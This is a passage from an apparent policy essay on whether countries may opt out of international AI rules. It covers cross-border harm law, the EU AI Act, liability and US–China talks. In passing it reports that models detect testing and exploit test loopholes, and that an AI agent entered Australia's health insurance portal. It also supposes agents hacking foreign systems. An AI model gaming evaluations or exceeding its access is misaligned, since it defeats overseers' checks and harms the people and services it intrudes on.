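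Political limits can distort safety tests too. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will help with information operations, organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of harmless requests but 18 per cent of those involving claims critical of China, many of which appear in mainstream reporting. Ten of the 19 models showed a drop of less than 10 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the claims about China than with the harmless requests. If countries agreed to treat refusals as a sign of safety, a model could score well because it was censored, so a country might have good reason to opt out of such a testing scheme.

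A state can also influence models it does not regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), an article in *Nature*, found that commercial models answered more favourably about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports this pattern for two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The influence probably comes through training data, which includes text from state-controlled media. It does not depend on any country opting out of an AI rule, and a treaty on AI models would not change state control of the media. An American developer could reduce the effect without China's agreement by choosing its training data more carefully.

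### When an exported norm harms people abroad

A person in Denmark who finds a Chinese chatbot evasive can use another one, so it is hard to call that a harm. It is easier to call it a harm if a Danish company builds its customer service or a school tutor on a Chinese model and tells nobody. Pupils using the tutor did not choose the model and do not know what it leaves out.

Disclosure would solve most of this problem. China could keep its political limits at home if developers told foreign customers what the limits were, and companies building on the models told their users. An importing country could impose that duty on businesses operating there without waiting for an agreement. Disclosure works less well where everyone depends on one or two cheap models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, already underpin services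 that affect billions of people. If a single foreign model wrote most of a country's schoolbooks, its developer would have a kind of power over that country's politics that disclosure could not remove.

American norms also spread to other countries. In 2016 Facebook deleted a Norwegian newspaper's post of the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. It then deleted the picture from the Norwegian prime minister's own page, before reversing course after protests. Facebook was applying its own worldwide rule on nudity, which no American law required and on which Norwegians had no vote. AI developers have a similar reason to build one assistant that behaves the same way everywhere.

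Rules about religious and moral tone can also spread abroad. A devout country may require assistants to speak respectfully of its faith, and a developer may apply the rule everywhere because that is cheaper. People elsewhere then get a more timid assistant. The devout country has done them little wrong as long as its rule covers only services offered inside its borders, because the developer chose to extend it. If the country demanded that developers enforce the rule worldwide, it would be deciding what foreigners may read. If it objects that people abroad use irreverent assistants, that is only disapproval and does not count as cross-border harm.

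Countries can differ about whether adults may read erotic fiction from a chatbot, as they do about films, because it affects nobody abroad. But a system that makes fake nude pictures of real people may have victims anywhere, even if all its paying customers are citizens of the country that allows it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses such images as an example of harm that can fall on victims rather than on the product's developer.

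### What the EU AI Act leaves to its members

Members may ban police from using live face recognition in public places or restrict it more than the Act does, but they may not allow more than the Act does. The Act allows it for three purposes: to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find people suspected of certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority normally has to approve each use beforehand.

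The harm test alone would also let a country choose looser rules, because most of the effects are domestic. The EU's limit makes more sense as part of a minimum set of rights. So does its ban on social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters. The Act forbids this even when a government does it entirely within its own borders.

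Denmark is exempt from the Act's limits on police biometrics because of its opt-out on police and justice. Ireland's exemption is narrower and applies only where Ireland has not joined the EU rules on police and judicial cooperation behind those limits. Both exemptions come from protocols to the EU treaties that are older than the Act, so they were not based on how far face recognition affects foreigners. They still fit the cross-border harm test fairly well, because the European Convention on Human Rights binds both countries and their police mostly operate within their own borders.

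Neither country has an exemption from the duties on the most capable general-purpose models, so this part of the Act closely follows the cross-border harm test. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the European Commission can also designate smaller ones. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights free of charge does not remove these duties. The Commission supervises the developers itself, so a member government can't attract them with a lenient regulator.

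On hiring, the EU's AI Act goes further than the cross-border harm test requires. It classes recruitment software as high-risk and gives developers the same duties in every member state, while letting each country protect workers more strongly. Trade explains these uniform duties better than harm to foreigners does, since a developer that meets a single set of rules can sell in all 27 countries.

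The Act also does little to prevent harm outside the EU. Its bans cover systems sold or used in the Union, so a European company could sell a social scoring system to a government elsewhere unless export controls prevented it. The duties on large models likewise concern risks "at Union level". This wording may seldom matter for weapons, since a model that endangers Kenya will usually endanger Europe too, but it could matter for a model that stirs up ethnic violence in a language few Europeans speak. A test based on harm to other countries would protect people outside the EU better than the Act does.

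### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed. A country that signs is not bound by the convention's duties until it ratifies. The convention needed five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it could take effect.

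Every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, it can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. It must declare which it will do, and it may change its declaration later.

Oddly, the convention gives countries a choice about AI whose effects can reach further. It covers a town council that uses software to assign school places, which affects the people who live there, but lets each government choose how to deal with a private developer that may have users in a hundred countries. Governments cannot opt out entirely, because any alternative measures must still serve the convention's purpose. But another government would find it hard to prove that vague voluntary guidelines fell short.

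The convention handles research better. It excludes systems still in development, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore plausibly cover a test in which AI agents break into a foreign health service's computers.

### The exemption for security

The AI Act and the convention both exempt the uses whose effects may reach furthest. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. It does apply if police later use the same system against ordinary crime. A party to the convention need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

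Armies and foreign intelligence services mainly target people in other countries, and their tools can spread further than intended. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, struck Ukraine and spread around the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million. The malware spread partly through an attack method widely believed to have leaked from the American National Security Agency. NotPetya involved no AI, but an AI agent that can find new ways into computers on its own could plausibly do more damage. Under the harm test, rules for such agents should be among the last that a country may opt out of.

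Governments have legal and practical reasons for the exemption. The EU treaties leave national security to each member, so the Act could not simply cover it. Inspectors can't easily check secret systems, and many governments would have refused to sign a convention that let foreign inspectors try. Other law still applies to military AI, including the rules of war and the ban on armed attack, but it mostly governs what a state does deliberately to an enemy. It sets far fewer requirements for how carefully a state must build and guard an AI system that could escape or leak.

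Work on AI safety often leaves out military uses. The World Internet Conference calls them an important part of the subject but excludes them from its assessment. Integration theory would predict this, because defence is a core state power. The military exemption may well last for decades, whether or not it is justified.

### Sorting the commitments

The table sorts commitments by what would happen if one country stayed out. "Optional" means a country may stay out, because the effects are mostly domestic or other countries can easily protect themselves. "Conditional" means it may stay out while it meets the condition shown. "Common" means it must take part, but may meet the duty through its own law. The minimum rights apply in all three categories.

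| Commitment | Result | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on police use of live face recognition | Optional | Most people on camera live in the country, and police abroad can check a match before acting on it |
| Rules on the religious tone of assistants and on erotic fiction for adults | Optional | A country can set rules for services offered inside its borders |
| Rules on AI in hiring | Optional | Each country can regulate the employers who hire there |
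| Limits on political censorship in exported models | Conditional | Developers tell customers abroad what the model will not discuss |
| A common system for marking AI-made pictures and recordings | Conditional | The country's own marks work with other countries' software |
| Measures against fake sexual images of real people | Conditional | The country acts on complaints from victims abroad as it does for its own residents |
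| Checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Conditional | No company in the country rents out that much |
| Safety rules for training the most capable models | Conditional | No developer in the country trains models above an agreed level of capability |
| Prompt reports of serious AI incidents | Common | Other countries cannot guard against a danger they have not heard about |
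| A ban on publishing models that give real help with weapons of mass harm | Common | No country can keep a published model out |
| Controls on AI agents that can attack computers, including military ones | Common | The effects can spread well beyond the target, though current law exempts security uses |

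## Who judges the harm, and what may be done about a country that stays out

A government that wants to let its developers publish powerful models will usually think the danger is small, while foreign governments, which get none of the revenue, may find it intolerable. Somebody has to decide who is right before the harm test can be applied, and even specialists disagree widely about catastrophic AI risk.

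In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a one in ten chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The rest gave a lower chance. An earlier example depended on the difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 20,000, but nobody can measure catastrophic risk that precisely.

People who worked on the same report can disagree widely about how to govern AI. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the 2026 report, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on building superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost everything, until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser to the report, and Sayash Kapoor was one of its writers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will spread over decades, as electricity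 did, and that governments should make society more resilient instead of restricting who can have the technology.

Governments also differ. President Trump called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November 2026 (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). A few days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a ban on superintelligence. India's technology minister tied safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues. People in Delhi may see a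 loss in a delay that people in California consider a minor precaution.

### Governments and scientists as judges

The simplest arrangement is to let each state judge its own opt-out. Its government can demand test results from its developers, so it may know more than anyone abroad. But it also collects tax from those developers, which gives it a financial interest in allowing the opt-out. The countries at risk would be biased the other way if they decided, because they lose little by forbidding another country's product and may help their own companies by doing so.

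Scientists without a stake in the product could do better, and two international scientific bodies now exist. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The other body is the group behind the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition.

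Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. They make no policy recommendations. Even if a much better-informed panel managed to establish that publishing a certain model raises the yearly chance of a deadly engineered epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 900, governments would still face the main decision, which is whether other countries must put up with the increase.

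Ho and colleagues expected that a scientific commission on advanced AI would have too little research to draw on and would face attempts to politicise its work. A panel is still worth having, because it makes it harder for one country to deny every danger, or for a rival to exaggerate the dangers, with false claims. But an American government that voted against the UN panel is unlikely to accept the panel's findings about an American developer.

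### The law of cross-border harm

International lawyers have dealt with a similar problem since at least the 1930s, when fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to arbitrators, who awarded $78,000 in damages and in 1941 set limits on the smelter's emissions. They held that no country may allow its territory to be used in a way that injures another country by fumes, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing.

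In 1996, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, confirmed that states have a broader duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. The Institut de Droit International (2023), an association of international lawyers, notes that the court derives the duty to prevent cross-border environmental harm from the due diligence a state owes in its own territory. Due diligence means taking proper care, so a state can meet the standard even if harm occurs. For areas outside any country, such as the high seas, the Institut de Droit International (2025) explained that due diligence requires states to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, including on private companies. The standard varies with the probability and degree of the risk, the available science and technology, and each state's resources. If the same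 factors apply to AI, the United States and China owe more care than Kenya does.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty in detail in its 2001 articles on prevention. They are not a treaty, but lawyers regard parts of them as a statement of existing law. They apply to lawful activities that risk "significant" harm abroad, which the commission explained as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. Its definition of risk expressly includes a low probability of disastrous harm. A country that followed the articles before one of its developers released a powerful model would:

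- require the developer to get permission, and assess the possible harm abroad
- notify the countries likely to suffer, if the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, and normally wait up to six months for their replies before deciding
- consult them, if they ask, and look for a solution that balances the interests on both sides
- take their interests into account if the talks fail and it decides to go ahead anyway

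The affected countries have a right to be heard but cannot veto the activity. A dangerous model might affect every country, and attackers would learn what to look for from a detailed notice sent to nearly 200 governments. The commission did allow a state to withhold information vital to its security or to protecting its industrial secrets.

The *Pulp Mills* case shows what such procedures achieve. A treaty required Uruguay to inform its joint river commission with Argentina before authorising mills on their shared river, but Uruguay authorised two without doing so. In 2010 the ICJ found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate, and held that general international law requires an environmental assessment where an industrial project may do significant harm across a border. But Argentina had not proved that the mill then operating polluted the river unlawfully, so the mill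 stayed open.

In July 2025 the ICJ ruled unanimously, in an advisory opinion that is not itself binding, that the duty of prevention applies to the climate. Under the opinion, a state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies, and the duty also binds countries outside the climate treaties. Carbon dioxide comes from every country, so the opinion makes it harder to argue that cross-border harm law fits only pollution from a single source near a border.

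AI fits the 2001 articles less easily, because they cover only harm that arises through an activity's physical consequences. They exclude the effects of monetary policy, for example, much as the harm test excludes ordinary price effects. Model weights posted online injure nobody until someone uses them, so a country could argue that publishing them falls outside the articles.

A related difficulty is showing that a country caused the harm. International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, meaning the harm would not have happened otherwise, from legal causation, meaning the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. An attacker who used one open model could often have used another, in which case the factual test fails for each country that published one. Foreseeability is easier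 to show, at least if a developer's own tests pointed to the danger.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, and that under the precautionary principle a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delay. They concede that scientists do not agree on how likely extinction is. Lawyers still dispute whether precaution is a binding principle, and a duty to regulate leaves governments wide freedom over how strictly to regulate. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, thinks autonomous systems also make it harder to establish who is responsible and who is in control. No international court appears to have applied the duty of prevention to AI yet, so these arguments still rely on analogy, though the analogy with activities that carry a low risk of disaster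 is a good one.

### Courts, shared decisions and the burden of proof

A court could rule on a particular opt-out, but only if both countries accept its authority. The United States ended its general acceptance of the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never made a general acceptance. Courts are also slow. Argentina sued Uruguay over a pulp mill in May 2006 and got its judgment in April 2010, by which time the mill had been running for more than two years. Developers would replace several generations of AI models during a case that long.

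The affected peoples and the country that wants to opt out could judge the harm together. If a simple majority were enough, thirty countries could vote to declare a rival's product dangerous. The European Banking Authority requires a majority both among countries in the banking union and among those outside it. This rule protects outsiders better, but a country that was the only outsider could veto a finding against itself.

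The International Law Commission proposed a more modest body, a fact-finding commission that any party may demand if the parties cannot settle their dispute within six months. Each side names one member, those members choose a neutral chair, and the parties must consider the findings in good faith. This seems the most promising arrangement for AI, if a scientific panel first sets out what is known in general. The fact-finding commission could then examine one country's safeguards and one model's test results. It would need access to material that companies guard closely, and a country could ignore its report, though doing so would do some damage to the country's reputation.

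A judge also needs to know which side has the burden of proof. Suppose a developer's tests cannot rule out that its model helps novices with biological weapons, as happened to several companies in 2025. On that evidence, the neighbours would lose if they had to prove the model dangerous, and the country of release would lose if it had to prove the model safe. Better testing may not remove this uncertainty soon because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

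In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ held that precaution did not reverse the burden of proof, which stayed with Argentina. The court's climate opinion is less favourable to outsiders. It says that a country outside the climate treaties may meet its duties by cooperating as fully as a member does. If it does not, it bears the full burden of showing that its policies comply.

A similar division would be fair for AI. The countries at risk would first have to show a credible mechanism for the harm, as the harm test already requires for unlikely disasters. The country staying out would then have to show that its safeguards protect other countries as well as the members' safeguards do. Its government controls the evidence and can produce its inspection records, though it could not prove that harm is impossible.

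### Claims of harm that protect an industry

A government can call a foreign model dangerous because it is dangerous, because it competes with domestic models, or both. After the Shenzhen summit, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said American laboratories' lead was the best defence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. A Chinese official could easily read this as commercial policy. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference report with Chinese and British co-leaders, criticised export controls and technological blockades as attempts to gain strategic advantage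 that leave less room for cooperation.

Trade lawyers can separate the two motives by looking at how a country pursues its stated aim. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles. Judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted the aim in 1998 but ruled against how the United States pursued it, because it had negotiated seriously with only some countries and insisted on nearly the same programme everywhere. After the United States offered negotiations and accepted other equally effective methods, the judges let the ban stand in 2001.

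An AI ban deserves more trust if the government applies the same rule to its own developers, accepts equivalent safeguards and will lift the ban when the evidence changes. A government that bans foreign open models over the risk of biological weapons, while its own companies publish equally capable ones, fails the first test. These tests do not require knowing the government's motives, which are often mixed. A weapons safeguard can still be useful even if a company profits from it.

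### What is left of the objection from consent

A country that never signed an AI agreement can object that others may not bind it without its consent. Treaty law supports this objection, since a treaty creates no duties for a country outside it unless that country agrees to them. The objection also rests on self-government, which is the main reason for allowing opt-outs.

International law includes custom as well as treaties. Customary law comes from what states generally do and accept as binding, and it applies without a signature. The duty to prevent significant cross-border harm is customary, which is why the ICJ could apply it in 2025 to countries outside the climate treaties. A country that refuses the treaty is therefore still bound by the duty.

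The consent of the people at risk also matters, and they never agreed to the danger. If a country wants to release a model and its neighbours object, one side will have to live with a decision it rejected. Anyone who defends a principle that protects only the releasing country needs to explain why that country's consent should count for more than its neighbours'.

Customary law has something like an opt-out. A state that objects clearly and consistently while a rule is forming may be exempt from it, though lawyers disagree about how far the exemption extends. American objections might therefore keep the United States outside a new customary rule specific to AI. They come too late to exempt it from the general duty to prevent cross-border harm, which it relied on against Canada in the Trail case. Peoples still under colonial rule when that case was decided in 1941 have a stronger objection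 to the duty's origins, but their governments have since endorsed it in UN declarations on the environment.

The objection holds against forcing a country into a particular institution, but it does not justify endangering others. The duty to take care leaves a country free to choose its own laws and regulator, as long as they work. Nobody may impose foreign inspectors, a common supervisor or a numerical limit on model size without its agreement. Customary law is also vague, so two governments can accept the same duty and disagree about whether publishing a given model breaches it.

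### Compensation and liability

When a country still stays out, the others can try to make staying out less attractive, but every available method has serious gaps. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which drew lessons for AI from international security agreements, left the question of how to respond to non-compliance for future work.

Members can pay an outsider to adopt a safeguard. This works best for governments that are willing but poor, such as those the ozone fund helped buy substitutes. Paying a rich country that hosts AI developers would reward it for refusing. It would also give the next member a reason to threaten to leave, as in the ten-country example.

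A country that stays out can instead pay the people it endangers. The country in the earlier calculation gained $800 million a year after counting its own share of the danger, but imposed an expected loss of $9.8 billion a year on others. If it had to pay them $9.8 billion each year, it would keep the safeguard. Suppose instead that it paid only after a disaster, and could pay at most $100 billion of the $10 trillion in damage. With a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster each year, its expected payment would be $100 million a year, and it would still be $700 million a year better off outside.

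In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks for models in the schemes that compensate people for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. A shared fund can pay victims quickly, without a long argument about fault. But if every contributor pays the same regardless of the risks it takes, a careless country gains nothing by becoming careful. Tran also doubts that taxpayers should insure private AI companies the way they insure vaccines, which clearly benefit the public.

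Liability puts the cost on the developer or the state that caused the harm. Under the main nuclear conventions, the operator of a power station pays for an accident without proof of fault, normally up to a limit, and must carry insurance. CCDCOE's *Transboundary harm*, a guide to the law of cyber operations, distinguishes this kind of liability from state responsibility, which requires a breach of international law. The distinction is useful for AI because, under liability without fault, victims could recover their losses even if the developer had been careful. The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on sharing such losses are not binding.

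Liability can affect a developer's behaviour before any harm occurs, because an insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. Tran reports that large insurers are testing policies for losses from chatbot errors. Victims abroad are harder to protect. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT wrongly implicated him in a bribery scandal, and even that small case raised questions about which country's courts and laws applied. If a clinic in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and it gives bad advice, the clinic's liability is fairly clear, but the law on the American developer's share is unsettled.

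States rarely pay each other for cross-border harm. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after one of its nuclear-powered satellites scattered debris there in 1978, about half of what Canada had claimed under a treaty both had joined. But the Soviet Union had not joined the nuclear liability conventions before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing for the damage.

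### Market access and certification

Members can make access to their markets depend on safeguards. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of an expert meeting on how Britain might do this. British law would apply to foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain. Britain would rely on credible assurances from another country's regulator. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no such bill.

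Threatening to exclude an outsider from members' markets changes its calculation if it has enough to lose. The country that gains $800 million a year by staying out might sell the members $5 billion of AI services a year, at a profit of 20 per cent. Exclusion would cost it $1 billion a year, so it would do better to comply. If the countries willing to exclude it accounted for only half of those sales, it would lose $500 million and stay out.

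The method still fails with developers that give their models away. Caputo and colleagues suggest attracting such developers with free safety tests and certificates. That may persuade a company that wants business customers, but it gives little leverage over one that does not. Exclusion also deprives members of useful products and invites retaliation. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, add that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules.

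Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation should certify whole jurisdictions. The organisation would check whether a country's AI regulation met a common standard, and the country would license its own companies. Members would refuse goods whose production used AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries specialised chips. A developer could not escape regulation by moving to a country with lax rules, because that country would lose its certificate.

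Civil aviation already does this on a small scale. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator judged that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when the regulator restored Mexico's rating. Airlines that had done nothing wrong therefore had a reason to press their government to improve. Developers in an uncertified country would have the same reason, and the benefit of a certificate would grow with each market that required one.

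AI is harder to inspect than an airline. A car may contain software that a programmer wrote with an uncertified model, and no customs officer could tell. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it leaves out the military systems whose effects may reach furthest across borders. It also needs a large group of countries to start, ideally including those that make the best chips and models. If those countries stay out, members have to exclude the products they most want.

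### The countries that are hardest to press

These methods work best on a country that needs the others more than they need it. The United States and China host most of the leading developers, and businesses elsewhere rely on their models. Many allies also depend on the United States for defence. The United States has already used threats of retaliation to win an exemption from the global minimum tax, and it could do the same over AI.

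The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, did so at the UN Security Council in September 2025, and the United States voted against the scientific panel five months later. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, A News reports. But he also told a Fox News reporter that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Apparently he objects more to institutions that could overrule the United States than to regulation itself.

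At home, Trump's government relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. Within a week Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". If the auditors are strict and publish what they find, the accord could count as evidence of American conduct. Otherwise the Danish or Kenyan government has no way to check that conduct and nowhere to complain.

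China's public position is nearly the opposite. It has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and the World Internet Conference recommends a global system centred on the UN. This position commits China to little as long as no such system restricts the open models that Chinese companies publish.

The two governments have made more progress with each other than through the UN. In late September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Both describe the subject as risks and benefits, but the American text calls the technology super intelligence and the Chinese text calls it AI. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected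 the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first round of talks in September, and that the next was set for 27 November.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi also agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary, but its commerce ministry that same week threatened countermeasures against the new American chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The leaders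 expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing is a start on one of the commitments that no country should be able to opt out of, but it doesn't directly help third countries. An OpenAI agent entered Australia's health insurance portal, and Australia would learn of the next such incident only if somebody chose to tell it.

Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join, but it left anyway. Cihon and colleagues suggest splitting a subject into several narrow agreements, so that powerful countries can accept some without having to accept all of them. The incident channel and the understanding on military decisions roughly fit this approach, though neither is very binding.

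On the earlier figures, each country would also suffer enough in a worldwide catastrophe that keeping the safeguard is in its own interest. Better evidence might therefore do more to persuade them than sanctions would, especially if American voters and AI researchers press for the same thing. Evidence will be less persuasive if each government believes that the other would take advantage of any restraint to get ahead. Frudd reports that Trump told reporters after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins".

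Smaller countries have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Netherlands restricted sales of them to China largely at American urging. It would find it much harder to restrict sales to American chipmakers, because the machines contain American parts and the country depends on the United States for its defence.
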